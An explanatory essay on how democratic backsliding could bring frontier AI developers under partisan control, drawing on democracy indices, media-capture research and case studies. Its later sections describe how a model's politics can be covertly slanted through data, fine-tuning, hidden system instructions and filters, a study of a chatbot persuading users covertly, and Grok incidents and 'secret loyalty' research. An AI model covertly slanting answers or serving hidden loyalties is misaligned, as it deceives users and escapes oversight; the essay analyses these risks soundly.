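# How democratic backsliding could bring frontier AI developers under partisan control

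## Democratic backsliding and who controls AI developers today

In democratic backsliding, an elected government gradually weakens the courts, elections, media and other checks that could restrain or remove it. Unlike the leaders of a coup, the government already holds office, usually after a fair election, and uses its powers to make itself harder to vote out. Backsliding can stop or reverse. If it goes far enough, the country becomes an electoral autocracy, which still holds elections but tilts them so heavily that the opposition can seldom win.

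Governments that weakened democracy have usually brought private companies such as broadcasters, telecom operators and internet firms under the ruling party's influence, mostly without nationalising them. A government could try the same with frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Partisan control here means using state power over a company to serve the ruling party rather than the public under general rules. A single threat or favour can be enough to count. Partisan control can be brief and may not lead to capture, a lasting condition in which formally independent firms or regulators serve those in power, whether or not anyone is still threatening them.

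### Why the steps look lawful

Until the end of the Cold War, democracies mostly ended through coups or crude election fraud. Since then, elected leaders have more often weakened them through statutes, appointments and administrative decisions. The political scientist Javier Corrales named this method autocratic legalism, and the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele later developed the idea. For example, a parliamentary majority changes how the country appoints judges, a regulator with new members declines to renew a company's licence, and the tax office later audits the company. Each step has a legal basis, and often a precedent in an established democracy, so objecting to any single step sounds pedantic. The steps do their damage in combination, because the judges who might have stopped the audit have already been replaced.

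Legal form also makes a political demand easier to enforce. Civil servants and banks will carry out a lawful order that they might refuse if it came only as a political demand, and a court needs a reason to strike the order down.

Single steps are therefore hard to interpret. When the US Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new 10 per cent global tariff under a different legal provision. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey by the Swedish research institute V-Dem, describes this as in effect circumventing the court. But a government that accepted the ruling and believed Congress had authorised the tariff under the other provision would have done the same. Trump's executive orders against law firms that had represented his political opponents are much harder to interpret charitably. Four federal judges held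 that those orders violated the firms' free speech rights and other constitutional protections, and the Justice Department appealed.

Politicians on both the left and the right have used this method. Nord and colleagues attribute most of the current worldwide decline in democracy to nationalist and far-right parties, but they date Bolivia's decline from the presidency of the left-wing Evo Morales.

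### What the indices show

Arguments about which countries are backsliding rely heavily on two indices. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate hundreds of narrow features of political life, such as whether the legislature investigates officials or whether journalists censor themselves. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers voting rights, clean elections, and freedom of speech and association. The liberal part covers civil liberties, equality before the law, and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive. Half of the weight goes to the product of the two parts, so a country with middling scores on both gets an overall score below either. For 2025 the United States scored 0.74 on the electoral part, 0.75 on the liberal part and 0.57 overall.

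The 0.57 score was down from 0.75 a year earlier, the country's largest one-year drop in data going back to 1789. The United States fell from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. Nord and colleagues reclassified it from a liberal democracy, which it had been for over 50 years, to an electoral democracy, a category for countries that hold free and fair elections but have weaker checks on the government. They calculate that a decline of this size took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, and about a decade each under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey.

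The fall is uneven. The score for legislative checks on the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, and V-Dem's experts now think Congress is unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive. The score for judicial checks slipped only from 0.90 to 0.84. The score for clean elections did not change, partly because the experts re-rate elections only in election years. The 2025 figure carries over their rating of the 2024 vote, which they judged free and fair, and the midterms of November 2026 will first count in the next edition. Going by these scores, an AI developer facing an unfair order can hope for much less help from a congressional committee than in 2024, and only a little less from a judge.

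Freedom House, an organisation in Washington that campaigns for democracy, measures something a little different: the political rights (up to 40 points) and civil liberties (up to 60) that people enjoy in practice. Outside analysts propose the scores, and expert advisers and regional specialists vet them, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). The latest figures for the four countries, from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* and from V-Dem, are these:

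| Country | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 (0–1) | V-Dem regime type | Freedom in the World score (0–100) | Freedom in the World status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.57 | Electoral democracy | 81 | Free |
| Hungary | 0.32 | Electoral autocracy | 65 | Partly Free |
| India | 0.26 | Electoral autocracy | 62 | Partly Free |
| Turkey | 0.11 | Electoral autocracy | 32 | Not Free |

All of these describe 2025, so Hungary's predate its election of April 2026.

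Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives the United States a score of 81, down 3 points in a year and its lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002. Among countries rated Free, only Bulgaria fell as far. The report cites gridlock in Congress, unilateral claims of executive power, reprisals for nonviolent speech and weaker safeguards against corruption. The United States has lost 12 points over two decades, under presidents of both parties.

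Later, separate assessments reached similar conclusions. Connecticut Public (2026) reported in March that Bright Line Watch, which surveys more than 500 US scholars, had placed the American system nearly midway between liberal democracy and dictatorship. In September, *Democracy indicators in US at lowest levels for 50 years, data shows* (Burke, 2026) reported that an intergovernmental study had found the administration to be undermining the rule of law.

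### Objections to the indices

Some of the sharpest criticism of V-Dem comes from four of its five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, who published a dissenting commentary in the same volume. They stand by the data but object to how it is presented. They criticize averages that India or the United States can swing, too little attention to uncertainty, "inflated language", and regime types whose cut-off points they call arbitrary. They point out that 175 of the 179 countries showed no statistically significant change between 2024 and 2025.

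The regime labels look like the weakest part of the evidence. V-Dem's table marks the United States with a plus sign, meaning it could still be a liberal democracy given measurement error. India is harder to label because Freedom House and V-Dem disagree on whether it is a democracy. Freedom House gives it 31 out of 40 points for political rights, one fewer than the United States, while V-Dem classes it as an autocracy.

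None of this casts doubt on the US decline, though. Even the four dissenters call it "the big story" of the year, and the country's fall of 0.18 is more than three times the margin of error V-Dem reports for its score.

Both indices rest on expert judgement, so if scholars as a group dislike a government, or all read the same alarming newspapers, their ratings could overstate the decline of its institutions. Surveying more scholars would not correct a bias they share. Countable facts help a little. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all of them minor by V-Dem's reckoning. But gridlock also produces few laws, and it began long before this presidency. The direction of the trend seems well supported, but its exact size seems much less certain.

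The administration rejects the charge. In The Public's Radio's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed global report finds*, White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales calls V-Dem's analysis "a ridiculous claim" and the organisation "blatantly biased". The government has a better argument. Trump won an election that V-Dem itself rates as free and fair. The theory of the unitary executive holds that the president must have sole authority over the executive branch. On this theory, an agency that can defy him is not accountable to anyone the voters chose, so putting it under his control makes the state more democratic. Nord and colleagues call this a fringe doctrine, which understates its standing. The Supreme Court relied on a version of it in 2020, when it struck down the job protection of the head of the consumer finance regulator. The majority in Congress belongs to the president's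 party and may simply agree with him.

A congressional committee may decline to investigate because it agrees with what the administration is doing, so a quiet Congress does not prove lawlessness. But a company that needs protection is just as exposed as if the committee had declined out of fear. The theory of presidential control has a similar gap. It covers who may give orders to an agency, but not whether an order serves the public or the party.

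### Who runs the developers

Most frontier AI developers are American, and a small number of people control them. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its board, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company after its restructuring in October 2025. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors, and Amazon and Google are large minority investors. Google develops its own models at Google DeepMind. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of its parent company, Alphabet, together hold about half of the shareholder votes through shares that carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta in the same way. Elon Musk controls xAI, which his rocket company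 SpaceX bought in February 2026.

The US federal government has by far the widest reach over these firms, since it regulates them, can prosecute them, buys from them and controls their exports. American states also have some power. Delaware law governs the internal affairs of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from OpenAI before allowing its restructuring to go ahead. Britain has jurisdiction over Google DeepMind's London headquarters, and the European Union regulates models sold in Europe regardless of who makes them. Notable developers outside the United States include Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The Chinese companies answer to a one-party state, so the risk of an elected government using its powers for partisan ends does not apply to them.

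Concentrated ownership can make an AI developer harder or easier for a government to control. A founder with most of the votes can refuse a minister's demands without fearing a shareholder revolt, but the minister also needs to persuade or intimidate only that one person.

### Telling regulation from partisan control

Governments have good reasons to regulate companies whose products can give bad medical advice or help people break into computer networks. A developer that dislikes a rule will be tempted to call it political. Five questions help to distinguish legitimate regulation from partisan control.

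1. Is the rule general, or aimed at one firm? A safety test for every model above a certain size burdens the government's friends and critics alike. Legislators can, however, draft a "general" rule with a threshold that only one company meets, and an order against a single firm is sometimes right, as when a regulator recalls one faulty product.
2. Do officials state their reasons and support them? Written reasons give a court something to test. National security is a real reason, and also the easiest to assert without evidence. Officials who cannot publish the evidence can still show it to a judge in closed session. It is a bad sign when the reason changes each time someone challenges it.
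3. Did the firm get notice and a hearing? A genuine emergency may justify acting first, but then the hearing should follow within days or weeks.
4. Would officials treat a friendly firm alike? This calls for a guess about something that did not happen, so it is the hardest to answer. The best evidence is a rival that did the same thing and met a different fate. Timing helps too, and so do officials' own words.
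5. Can a court or a later government undo it? A right of appeal is worth little to a company that will lose its customers before the ruling. Some steps are also harder to reverse than others. A new government can repeal an order in an afternoon, but it cannot call back copies of a model's weights, the numbers a trained model consists of. In Poland, Nord and colleagues note, the coalition that took office after the 2023 election has struggled to undo some of its predecessor's legacy.

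The answers do not add up to a score. A clumsy rule that affects every firm equally is only bad regulation. How a friendly firm is treated in comparison is usually the best evidence of motive, while whether the action can be reversed affects how much harm a bad motive can do. The same questions apply to favours, such as a contract or an exemption, which firms seldom complain about.

In a hypothetical case, public hospitals use a medical assistant made by a developer called Larch, under a licence from the health ministry. Two weeks after the assistant gave users an accurate and unflattering summary of a scandal in the ruling party, the ministry suspends the licence. It does not suspend the licence of Alder, a rival that sells a similar product under the same scheme. The ministry gives a reasonable justification, publishing three answers in which Larch's assistant got a drug dose wrong. The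 suspension takes effect the same day, without notice, and the ministry promises a hearing later. A newspaper then obtains the ministry's test results, which show that Alder's assistant made the same three mistakes. Alder, whose owner is a large donor to the ruling party, keeps its licence. Larch can appeal, but its hospital contracts run out in three months and the court will not hear the case for eight.

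The dosing errors are real, and a ministry that suspended both products until the companies fixed them would be doing its job. Suspending only Larch is partisan control, and the main evidence is that Alder's assistant also made dosing errors but was not suspended. If Alder's assistant had given the right doses, the same order against Larch would look like hasty but defensible safety regulation, even with its suspicious timing and the lack of a hearing.

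## How governments capture an industry without taking it over

The word "capture" comes from the economics of regulation, where it describes an agency that ends up serving the industry it oversees. Media scholars borrowed it to describe mostly the reverse, in which private newspapers and broadcasters serve the government. Marius Dragomir, who directs the Media and Journalism Research Center, describes captured media as part of a cartel of government and business that controls information to protect its access to public resources. Hundreds of outlets may keep publishing, but few seriously challenge those in power.

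### Four components and their usual order

*The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) divides the process into four components. The government takes control of the media regulator, which can then favour friendly outlets with licences and enforce content rules against critical ones. It puts loyalists in charge of the public broadcaster. It steers state money, mostly advertising, to outlets that support it. Finally, businesspeople allied with the government buy up independent outlets. They can afford to lose money on a newspaper if they earn it back through state contracts or regulatory favours.

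The components tend to accumulate in roughly that order. Dragomir's 2019 report *Media Capture in Europe* explains that the regulator usually comes first because it is the easiest target, since politicians already appoint its members and approve its budget. Each step then makes the next easier. An ally of the government can cheaply buy an outlet that has lost state advertising, and a loyal regulator is unlikely to object to the sale.

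Hungary followed the sequence closely. Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, and within months a new law created a powerful media regulator led by a political appointee with a nine-year term. Loyalists took over the public broadcaster, and state advertising moved to friendly outlets. In 2018, nearly 500 outlets came together under one pro-government foundation, bypassing competition law.

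Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey reached a similar result with little new media law, because media owners already depended on state contracts for their construction and energy businesses. In Bulgaria, rival networks of wealthy owners captured much of the media without any dominant party directing them. Dragomir presents the framework as a map, not a fixed path. His main examples are countries where capture went far, so they cannot show how often a government takes over a regulator and gets no further.

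Capture through ownership applies most directly to AI, because several of the people who control the leading developers also own rocket, advertising or cloud businesses that need the government's goodwill. Governments can also use state money, through contracts instead of advertising. Dragomir thinks journalism's poor finances made capture possible in every country he studied. AI developers have growing sales to private customers, which should make them harder to put under financial pressure than newspapers. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on outside investors, who may be scared off by a dispute with the government.

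The United States has no agency that licenses AI models the way the Federal Communications Commission licenses broadcasters. The relevant powers, such as export licensing and merger approval, are spread across several departments and agencies. This dispersal does little to protect developers, because the president already directs most of those bodies and would not need to capture them first.

No democracy runs an AI system with the reach and public trust of a national broadcaster, so a ruling party that wanted one would have to get it from a private developer.

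### The cost of silencing everyone

Dragomir's framework describes the methods of capture but not what limits them. The economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat studied those limits with a simple model of bribery in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (2006). In the model, a bad politician is in office and voters don't yet know it, but all *n* media outlets have proof. An outlet that publishes alone earns *a*, the full value of the audience for the story. If several publish, they share *a* equally. A single report is enough to inform every voter and cost the politician the next election.

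Before anyone publishes, the politician privately offers each outlet something to keep quiet. Staying in office is worth r to the politician. Hidden or indirect rewards are wasteful and legally risky, so giving an outlet a benefit of 1 costs the politician τ (tau). The result follows in four steps.

1. Buying only some of the outlets is useless, because one report informs everybody. The politician buys all of them or none.
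2. An outlet that receives an offer can therefore infer that the others are getting offers they will accept. If it refuses, it will be the only one with the story and will earn a, not its usual share of a.
3. Each outlet must therefore receive at least a, which costs the politician τ × a.
4. Silencing the whole industry costs n × τ × a. The politician can afford it if n × τ × a is no more than r.

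Suppose a politician can spend up to 100 on bribes (r), an outlet would earn 10 by being the only one to publish the truth (a), and the politician must spend 1.5 for every 1 an outlet receives (τ). Each outlet then costs 15 to bribe, so the politician can afford six for 90 but not seven for 105. If all six published, each would earn only about 1.7, but the politician has to give each one 10 because any of them could threaten to be the only one that tells the truth.

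Ownership matters mainly through τ. Besley and Prat expect state-owned outlets to be the cheapest to influence, unless their rules guarantee real independence, as at the BBC. A conglomerate is also fairly cheap to influence, because the government can reward its other businesses. Companies with many small shareholders, or with foreign owners, should be more expensive. τ can fall below 1 if a favour, such as a merger approval, costs the politician little and is worth a lot to the owner. At τ = 0.5, the politician in the example could afford 20 outlets.

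With the same numbers, silencing five AI developers would cost 75 and silencing four would cost 60, both within the budget of 100. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values. For an AI developer, a would be the gain from being the only company whose models still gave honest answers about the government. Many customers pay for help with programming or office work and might not switch because of a slanted answer about a minister, so a could be low and silence cheap. If they came to distrust the company's answers in general, a would be much higher.

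Besley and Prat also let new firms enter the industry at a fixed cost. Higher entry costs mean fewer outlets and easier capture, which is a concern for AI, where a new competitor needs enormous amounts of computing power. They also found that a captured industry can have more outlets than a free one, because firms enter hoping to be paid for their silence. That would fit the media markets Dragomir describes, which are crowded with compliant outlets.

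Besley and Prat offer rough evidence from 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the main newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where a few firms dominated the newspaper market, the average was 10.8 years, against 5.3 elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn against reading these differences as cause and effect. A ruler who stays for decades also has more time to take over newspapers.

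Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020) argue in *The Price of Silence* that more competition does not always make capture harder, because it also leaves each outlet poorer and so cheaper to buy. In their model, many voters do not look for political news, so the politician can leave a few outlets free and still win. The others are then cheaper to buy, because an outlet that refused the money and published would have to share the story with the free ones. With ten outlets in the calculation above, buying all of them costs 150. If the politician can tolerate one free outlet, each of the other nine would earn only 5 by publishing, and buying all nine costs 67.5.

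Trombetta and Rossignoli show that the total cost of capture can fall towards zero as outlets multiply, provided that profits rise more than proportionally with readership. With only four or five frontier developers, AI is far from that extreme. But their point about tolerating a free outlet still applies, since a government might ignore a developer that few people use.

A government that wants to silence the press needs every newspaper to cooperate, but one that wants an AI developer's help with surveillance or propaganda needs only one capable firm. A second or third developer then gives no protection, and competition between them may even lower the price of that help.

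### Threats instead of payments

In Besley and Prat's basic model, the politician can reward outlets but not punish them. If the politician can also impose a loss of p on any outlet that publishes, for example by cancelling its licence, publishing alone is worth only a − p, and each outlet will keep quiet for τ × (a − p). With p = 6 and the other numbers unchanged, each outlet costs 6 to silence, so the politician can afford to silence 16 outlets instead of 6. Once p reaches 10, the politician can silence any number of outlets without paying anything, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

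But the threat works only if the outlets believe it. If a court would block the punishment half the time, a penalty of 12 falls to 6 on average, and the politician has to start paying again. If the courts always block it at once, the limit goes back to six outlets. A judge who rules quickly can therefore help even firms that never go to court.

The politician must also be willing to face the consequences of punishing firms. Closing one television channel may have few consequences, while closing all of them would be a national scandal, so firms that refuse together are much safer than a firm that refuses alone. Four or five AI developers could in principle agree on a common line more easily than hundreds of newspapers could. But they are also rivals, and if one loses its government contracts, the others can win them, so each has a reason to let another take the risk of refusing.

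### What Montesinos paid

Peru provides an unusually detailed test of these ideas. During Alberto Fujimori's presidency in the 1990s, his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and media owners. Montesinos asked for receipts, had some recipients sign contracts, and secretly filmed many of the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compile the bribes for 1998 to 2000:

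| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 (partly a guess) |
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | About $500,000 for Channels 2 and 5, $1.5 million for Channel 4 | Over $3 million |

Montesinos bribed all five private broadcasters, and the government already controlled the state channel. Some newspapers were paid by the piece, and one tabloid earned $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline.

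The pattern fits the logic of Besley and Prat's model. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so he could replace a member who asked for too much, but he could not replace a large television channel, because any one of them could have informed the whole country by itself. The model's budget condition also held, since the bribes in the table came to roughly $3.5 million a month and, according to his bookkeeper, his agency was taking in $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000.

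McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government, stronger than the courts or the opposition, which goes a little too far. A bribe has to cover what the recipient gives up, and a channel owner gives up far more income than a judge on a modest salary. Montesinos must have valued a quiet television channel at no less than he paid, but he may have valued a compliant supreme court at far more than it cost him.

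The records also show how he held people to illegal bargains that no court would enforce. He paid in monthly instalments, so recipients would lose money if they stopped cooperating, and the videos proved their guilt. Channel 2 signed a contract that let him see each day's news before it aired and barred the channel from mentioning candidates without his written approval. With prominent people, he preferred payments to violence. When a subordinate suggested threatening to kill a television owner, he rejected it as clumsy and mad. McMillan and Zoido suggest that such threats might have scared others away from dealing with him.

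Montesinos left one television channel alone, a cable service called Channel N that most Peruvians could not afford and that had an audience in the tens of thousands. In the basic model a single free outlet ruins the scheme, but Montesinos apparently thought, much as Trombetta and Rossignoli would, that this one was too small to matter. He was right about the May 2000 election, but in September Channel N broadcast a leaked tape of him paying an opposition congressman $15,000 to change sides. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. The channel could do this only because Montesinos had filmed his own crimes and somebody had leaked the film, but its small audience did grow once there was something to see.

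### One free channel in Russia

A single independent outlet's effect on an election is harder to measure, because people choose what they watch. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) avoids this problem for Russia's 1999 parliamentary election by comparing otherwise similar places with and without NTV, then the only national television channel independent of the government. NTV's signal reached about three quarters of the population, and which places received it was close to accidental after accounting for differences such as a town's size and wealth.

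Access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. People who watched the channel were also more likely to vote for the opposition than their stated intentions a month earlier suggested.

Effects of this size help explain why a government would pay heavily or make threats to silence the last free channel, and why the state-controlled gas company Gazprom seized NTV in 2001. But NTV's owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, used the channel to attack his political opponents, so the study measured the effect of a hostile channel rather than of impartial news. Russians in 1999 also had few sources that could rival national television. People who ask an AI model about an election today can usually check the answer elsewhere, so the effect of one independent developer could be much smaller. Nobody has yet measured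 it in a comparable way.

### Complying before anyone asks

Montesinos reviewed the news himself, but the Russian government uses a method that needs less supervision. Dragomir describes informal weekly meetings at which officials from the presidential administration and senior editors in effect settle the themes and framing of the coming week's coverage. Editors have to work out for themselves how to treat stories that the meetings didn't cover. According to the Russian journalism scholar Ilya Yablokov, whom Dragomir cites, they learn what counts as *adekvatny* ("adequate") and adjust their coverage without waiting for instructions.

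This second part is anticipatory compliance, which means doing what you believe those in power want before they ask. It usually begins when a firm sees a rival lose a licence or a contract and tries to guess what the rival did wrong. Because the firm does not know exactly where the limit is and a mistake would be damaging, it keeps well inside the limit and may give up more than the government would have demanded. Other firms then copy it. No official has issued an order that the firm could challenge in court, and its managers can truthfully say that nobody told them what to do.

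Russian editors face far harsher penalties than American executives, so self-censorship should be weaker in a democracy. It is also hard to prove. A developer might train its model to avoid questions about a minister's finances because it fears either the government or a libel suit. An outsider would see the same refusals either way, unless the model freely answered the same questions about opposition politicians.

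Such changes would be less visible in an AI model than in a newspaper, because a model answers each person separately and in private, while a newspaper's readers all see the same front page. Dragomir argues that capture through informal pressure and business ties is harder to challenge in court, and to undo after a change of government, than capture through new laws and regulators.

### When the state depends on the firm

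Sometimes the government needs the firm more than the firm needs the government. *From Economic to Political Power* (Khomyanin and Prüfer, 2026) models this situation after a 2024 clash between Elon Musk and Brazil's Supreme Court.

In their model, a government and a single firm both build infrastructure such as internet connections, and the firm builds more cheaply. Voters who get no connection blame the government. The firm's owner also wants to engage in political activity that harms society, such as running a platform that spreads misinformation, and the government can ban it. If both sides know when their dealings will end, the government bans the activity. The firm could threaten to stop building, but the government wouldn't believe it because building is profitable.

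If the relationship has no fixed end, the firm can afford to stop building for a while after a ban, because this makes its next threat believable. The government may then tolerate the activity as long as the harm is no greater than the loss it would suffer if the firm withdrew. In Khomyanin and Prüfer's worked example, the most harm it will accept is

(1 + γ)² / (2 × (1 + c)²)

where γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how much the government suffers from unhappy voters, and c is the firm's building cost as a fraction of the government's. Suppose the firm builds at half the cost, so c = 0.5. A government that depends heavily on voters (γ = 0.8) will accept harm of up to 0.72, on a scale where connecting the whole population is worth 1. A government that mostly ignores voters (γ = 0.2) will accept only 0.32. Other things equal, democracies are therefore easier for such a firm to push around.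 Khomyanin and Prüfer add that a democratic government also cares more about the harm, which pulls the other way.

This outcome is possible in the model but not inevitable, because other outcomes are also stable. The model assumes that the firm has no competitors.

The Brazilian case supports the model only weakly. The court had ordered Musk's social network X to block certain accounts and appoint a legal representative. When X refused, the court banned it and froze the assets of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. Starlink had only about 300,000 users in the country, but some remote communities in the Amazon had no good alternative. Starlink at first said it would not block X until the court released its money. But Musk never explicitly threatened to cut off the service, and Starlink gave in when it risked losing its operating licence. One reason may be that the demands came from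 a court rather than the elected government the model describes, and judges do not have to face voters who have lost their internet connection.

Khomyanin and Prüfer also cite a dispute between OpenAI and the European Union. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened to pull the company out of the EU over its planned AI law, then backed down. OpenAI was defending its business and had no wider political aim, and Europe did not yet depend on its products.

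Dragomir thinks technology billionaires are driving media capture in the United States more than politicians are, by buying news organisations, funding newsrooms and controlling the platforms that distribute the news. This is good evidence of their power over the media, but weaker evidence of their power over the government, which has also used investigations and merger reviews to win concessions from media owners.

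A government agency that built its work around one developer's AI models would disrupt that work by punishing the developer, so its threats would be less credible. The developer's owner could use this to resist an improper order or to demand favours. The agency would also have a stronger reason to bring the company under its control. If several developers sold models of similar quality, the agency could punish one and switch to another. Having more developers makes it more expensive for a government to buy everyone's silence, but it also makes each one easier to replace and therefore easier to threaten.

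## What a ruling party could gain from control of an AI developer

A government that controls a newspaper can influence what its readers see. An AI developer has several other assets that a ruling party might want, and the party may need only one of them. The table gives a rough account of what a party could do with each, how many people inside the company would have to know, and whether outsiders could tell. The third column is an estimate because developers don't publish how many employees hold which permissions.

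| What there is to control | What a party could do with it | Who inside would have to know | Could outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model answers and what it refuses | Slant answers or bury a scandal | One engineer to edit instructions, perhaps dozens of people to retrain the model | Usually, if they ask the right questions |
| Who gets access | Give allies a stronger model, or cut off critics | Sales, legal and security staff | Customers would notice a refusal but might not learn the reason |
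| What the company knows about its users | Identify critics and learn opponents' plans | A few lawyers and engineers | Rarely |
| Model weights and computing power | Run a copy without safeguards, or leave a rival short of capacity | A few people to copy the weights, many more to run them at scale | Rarely for a copy, more easily for a large loss of capacity |
| Unreleased models | Use abilities that nobody else has | A few executives and engineers | Rarely, until the effects appear |

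Some of these moves would look like ordinary business decisions. A developer that fears criminal misuse has good reason to release a powerful model only to selected customers. A ruling party in control of the developer could give the same reason for supplying its own ministries while keeping the model from courts, journalists and the opposition. Developers can also forbid certain uses in their terms, which led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

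### How a developer changes a model's politics

A developer can influence a model's political behaviour at four points.

1. **Training data.** A model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. The developer could remove reports of a scandal from the collection or add thousands of friendly articles. This is slow and imprecise. The developer has to do it before an expensive training run, and the model may still pick up the story from texts that mention it in passing.
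2. **Fine-tuning.** The developer then trains the model further on chosen examples. Staff write model answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the training adjusts the weights so that the preferred kind becomes more likely. To protect a minister, they could consistently prefer answers that describe proven bribes as "allegations", then check that the model does the same with new questions. The slant is now in the weights, so it affects everyone who uses them.
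3. **System instructions.** The developer places hidden text in front of every conversation, telling the model how to behave. Anyone with permission to edit this text can change the model's behaviour for all users within minutes, and change it back just as fast.
4. **Output filters.** A separate program reads the question or the draft answer and blocks or edits it. The model itself stays the same.

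System instructions and filters are cheap enough for a small research team to use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instructed a chatbot to argue covertly against its users' opinions. A second AI model flagged closing paragraphs that raised the subject clumsily, and the software deleted them before users saw them. A censor could delete a politician's name in the same way.

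Fine-tuning can have side effects that reveal it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models only on insecure computer code. The models then endorsed violence and claimed that AIs should enslave humans. A model trained to defend one minister might likewise defend corruption in general.

A model can have a political slant without government interference. Unelected developers already decide how their models discuss abortion or immigration. President Trump presented his July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing as a correction of such bias. An elected government can reasonably object to the political slant of a product it buys, but the objection becomes partisan when the government demands balance on its opponents' favourite subjects and deference on its own.

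### What happened with DeepSeek and Grok

Chinese models are an example of systematic political control. According to *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026), a technical document from a national standards committee says that generative AI must not produce content that violates "core socialist values". The DeepSeek chatbot declines to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwanese independence.

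In January 2025 the software-testing company Promptfoo sent DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and the model refused about 85 per cent of them. Slanted answers are harder to measure than refusals on this scale, because testers need something to compare them with. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

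These tests were possible because the testers could make comparisons with other countries' models and had nothing to fear from Beijing. An American agency has a much weaker incentive to look for answers that favour the American president. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, and within a month the US company Perplexity had retrained the model to answer the questions it had refused. Customers of a developer that keeps its weights private couldn't do this.

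The best-documented sudden political changes in a Western model occurred in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Musk had promoted this claim, but xAI blamed an unauthorised edit and began publishing Grok's system instructions. In July, after xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi messages. The company removed that instruction and apologised.

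That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. This was subtler, because the model's answers could look like the result of ordinary research. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference, cites a case of this kind as a reason to study hidden loyalties now.

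There is no public evidence that a government asked for any of these changes. If xAI's account is right, a single employee with editing permission changed what millions of people read, and the company's controls didn't stop it. Users caught the South African episode within hours because it was clumsy. A change that affected only questions about one minister's finances could have lasted much longer.

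### How far a chatbot could move opinion

AI models can now out-argue professionals in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. In the fourth, participants who talked to canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for Save the Children gave about 7p more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Those who talked to the AI model gave 21p more.

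The AI models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones.

Among the participants who answered again five to ten months later, though, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also volunteered for a paid study and talked for a median of 14 minutes. Few people would talk that long with a chatbot that started arguing with them about a political issue such as tax policy.

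Velez and colleagues tested how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect remains in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. A third group used only the unmodified chatbot.

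Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert version raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, although the researchers had picked a topic that touches on work and money and had added features to encourage economic questions. Four in ten users never encountered the subject. Those who did got a median of 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version, and people with more exposure were no more persuaded.

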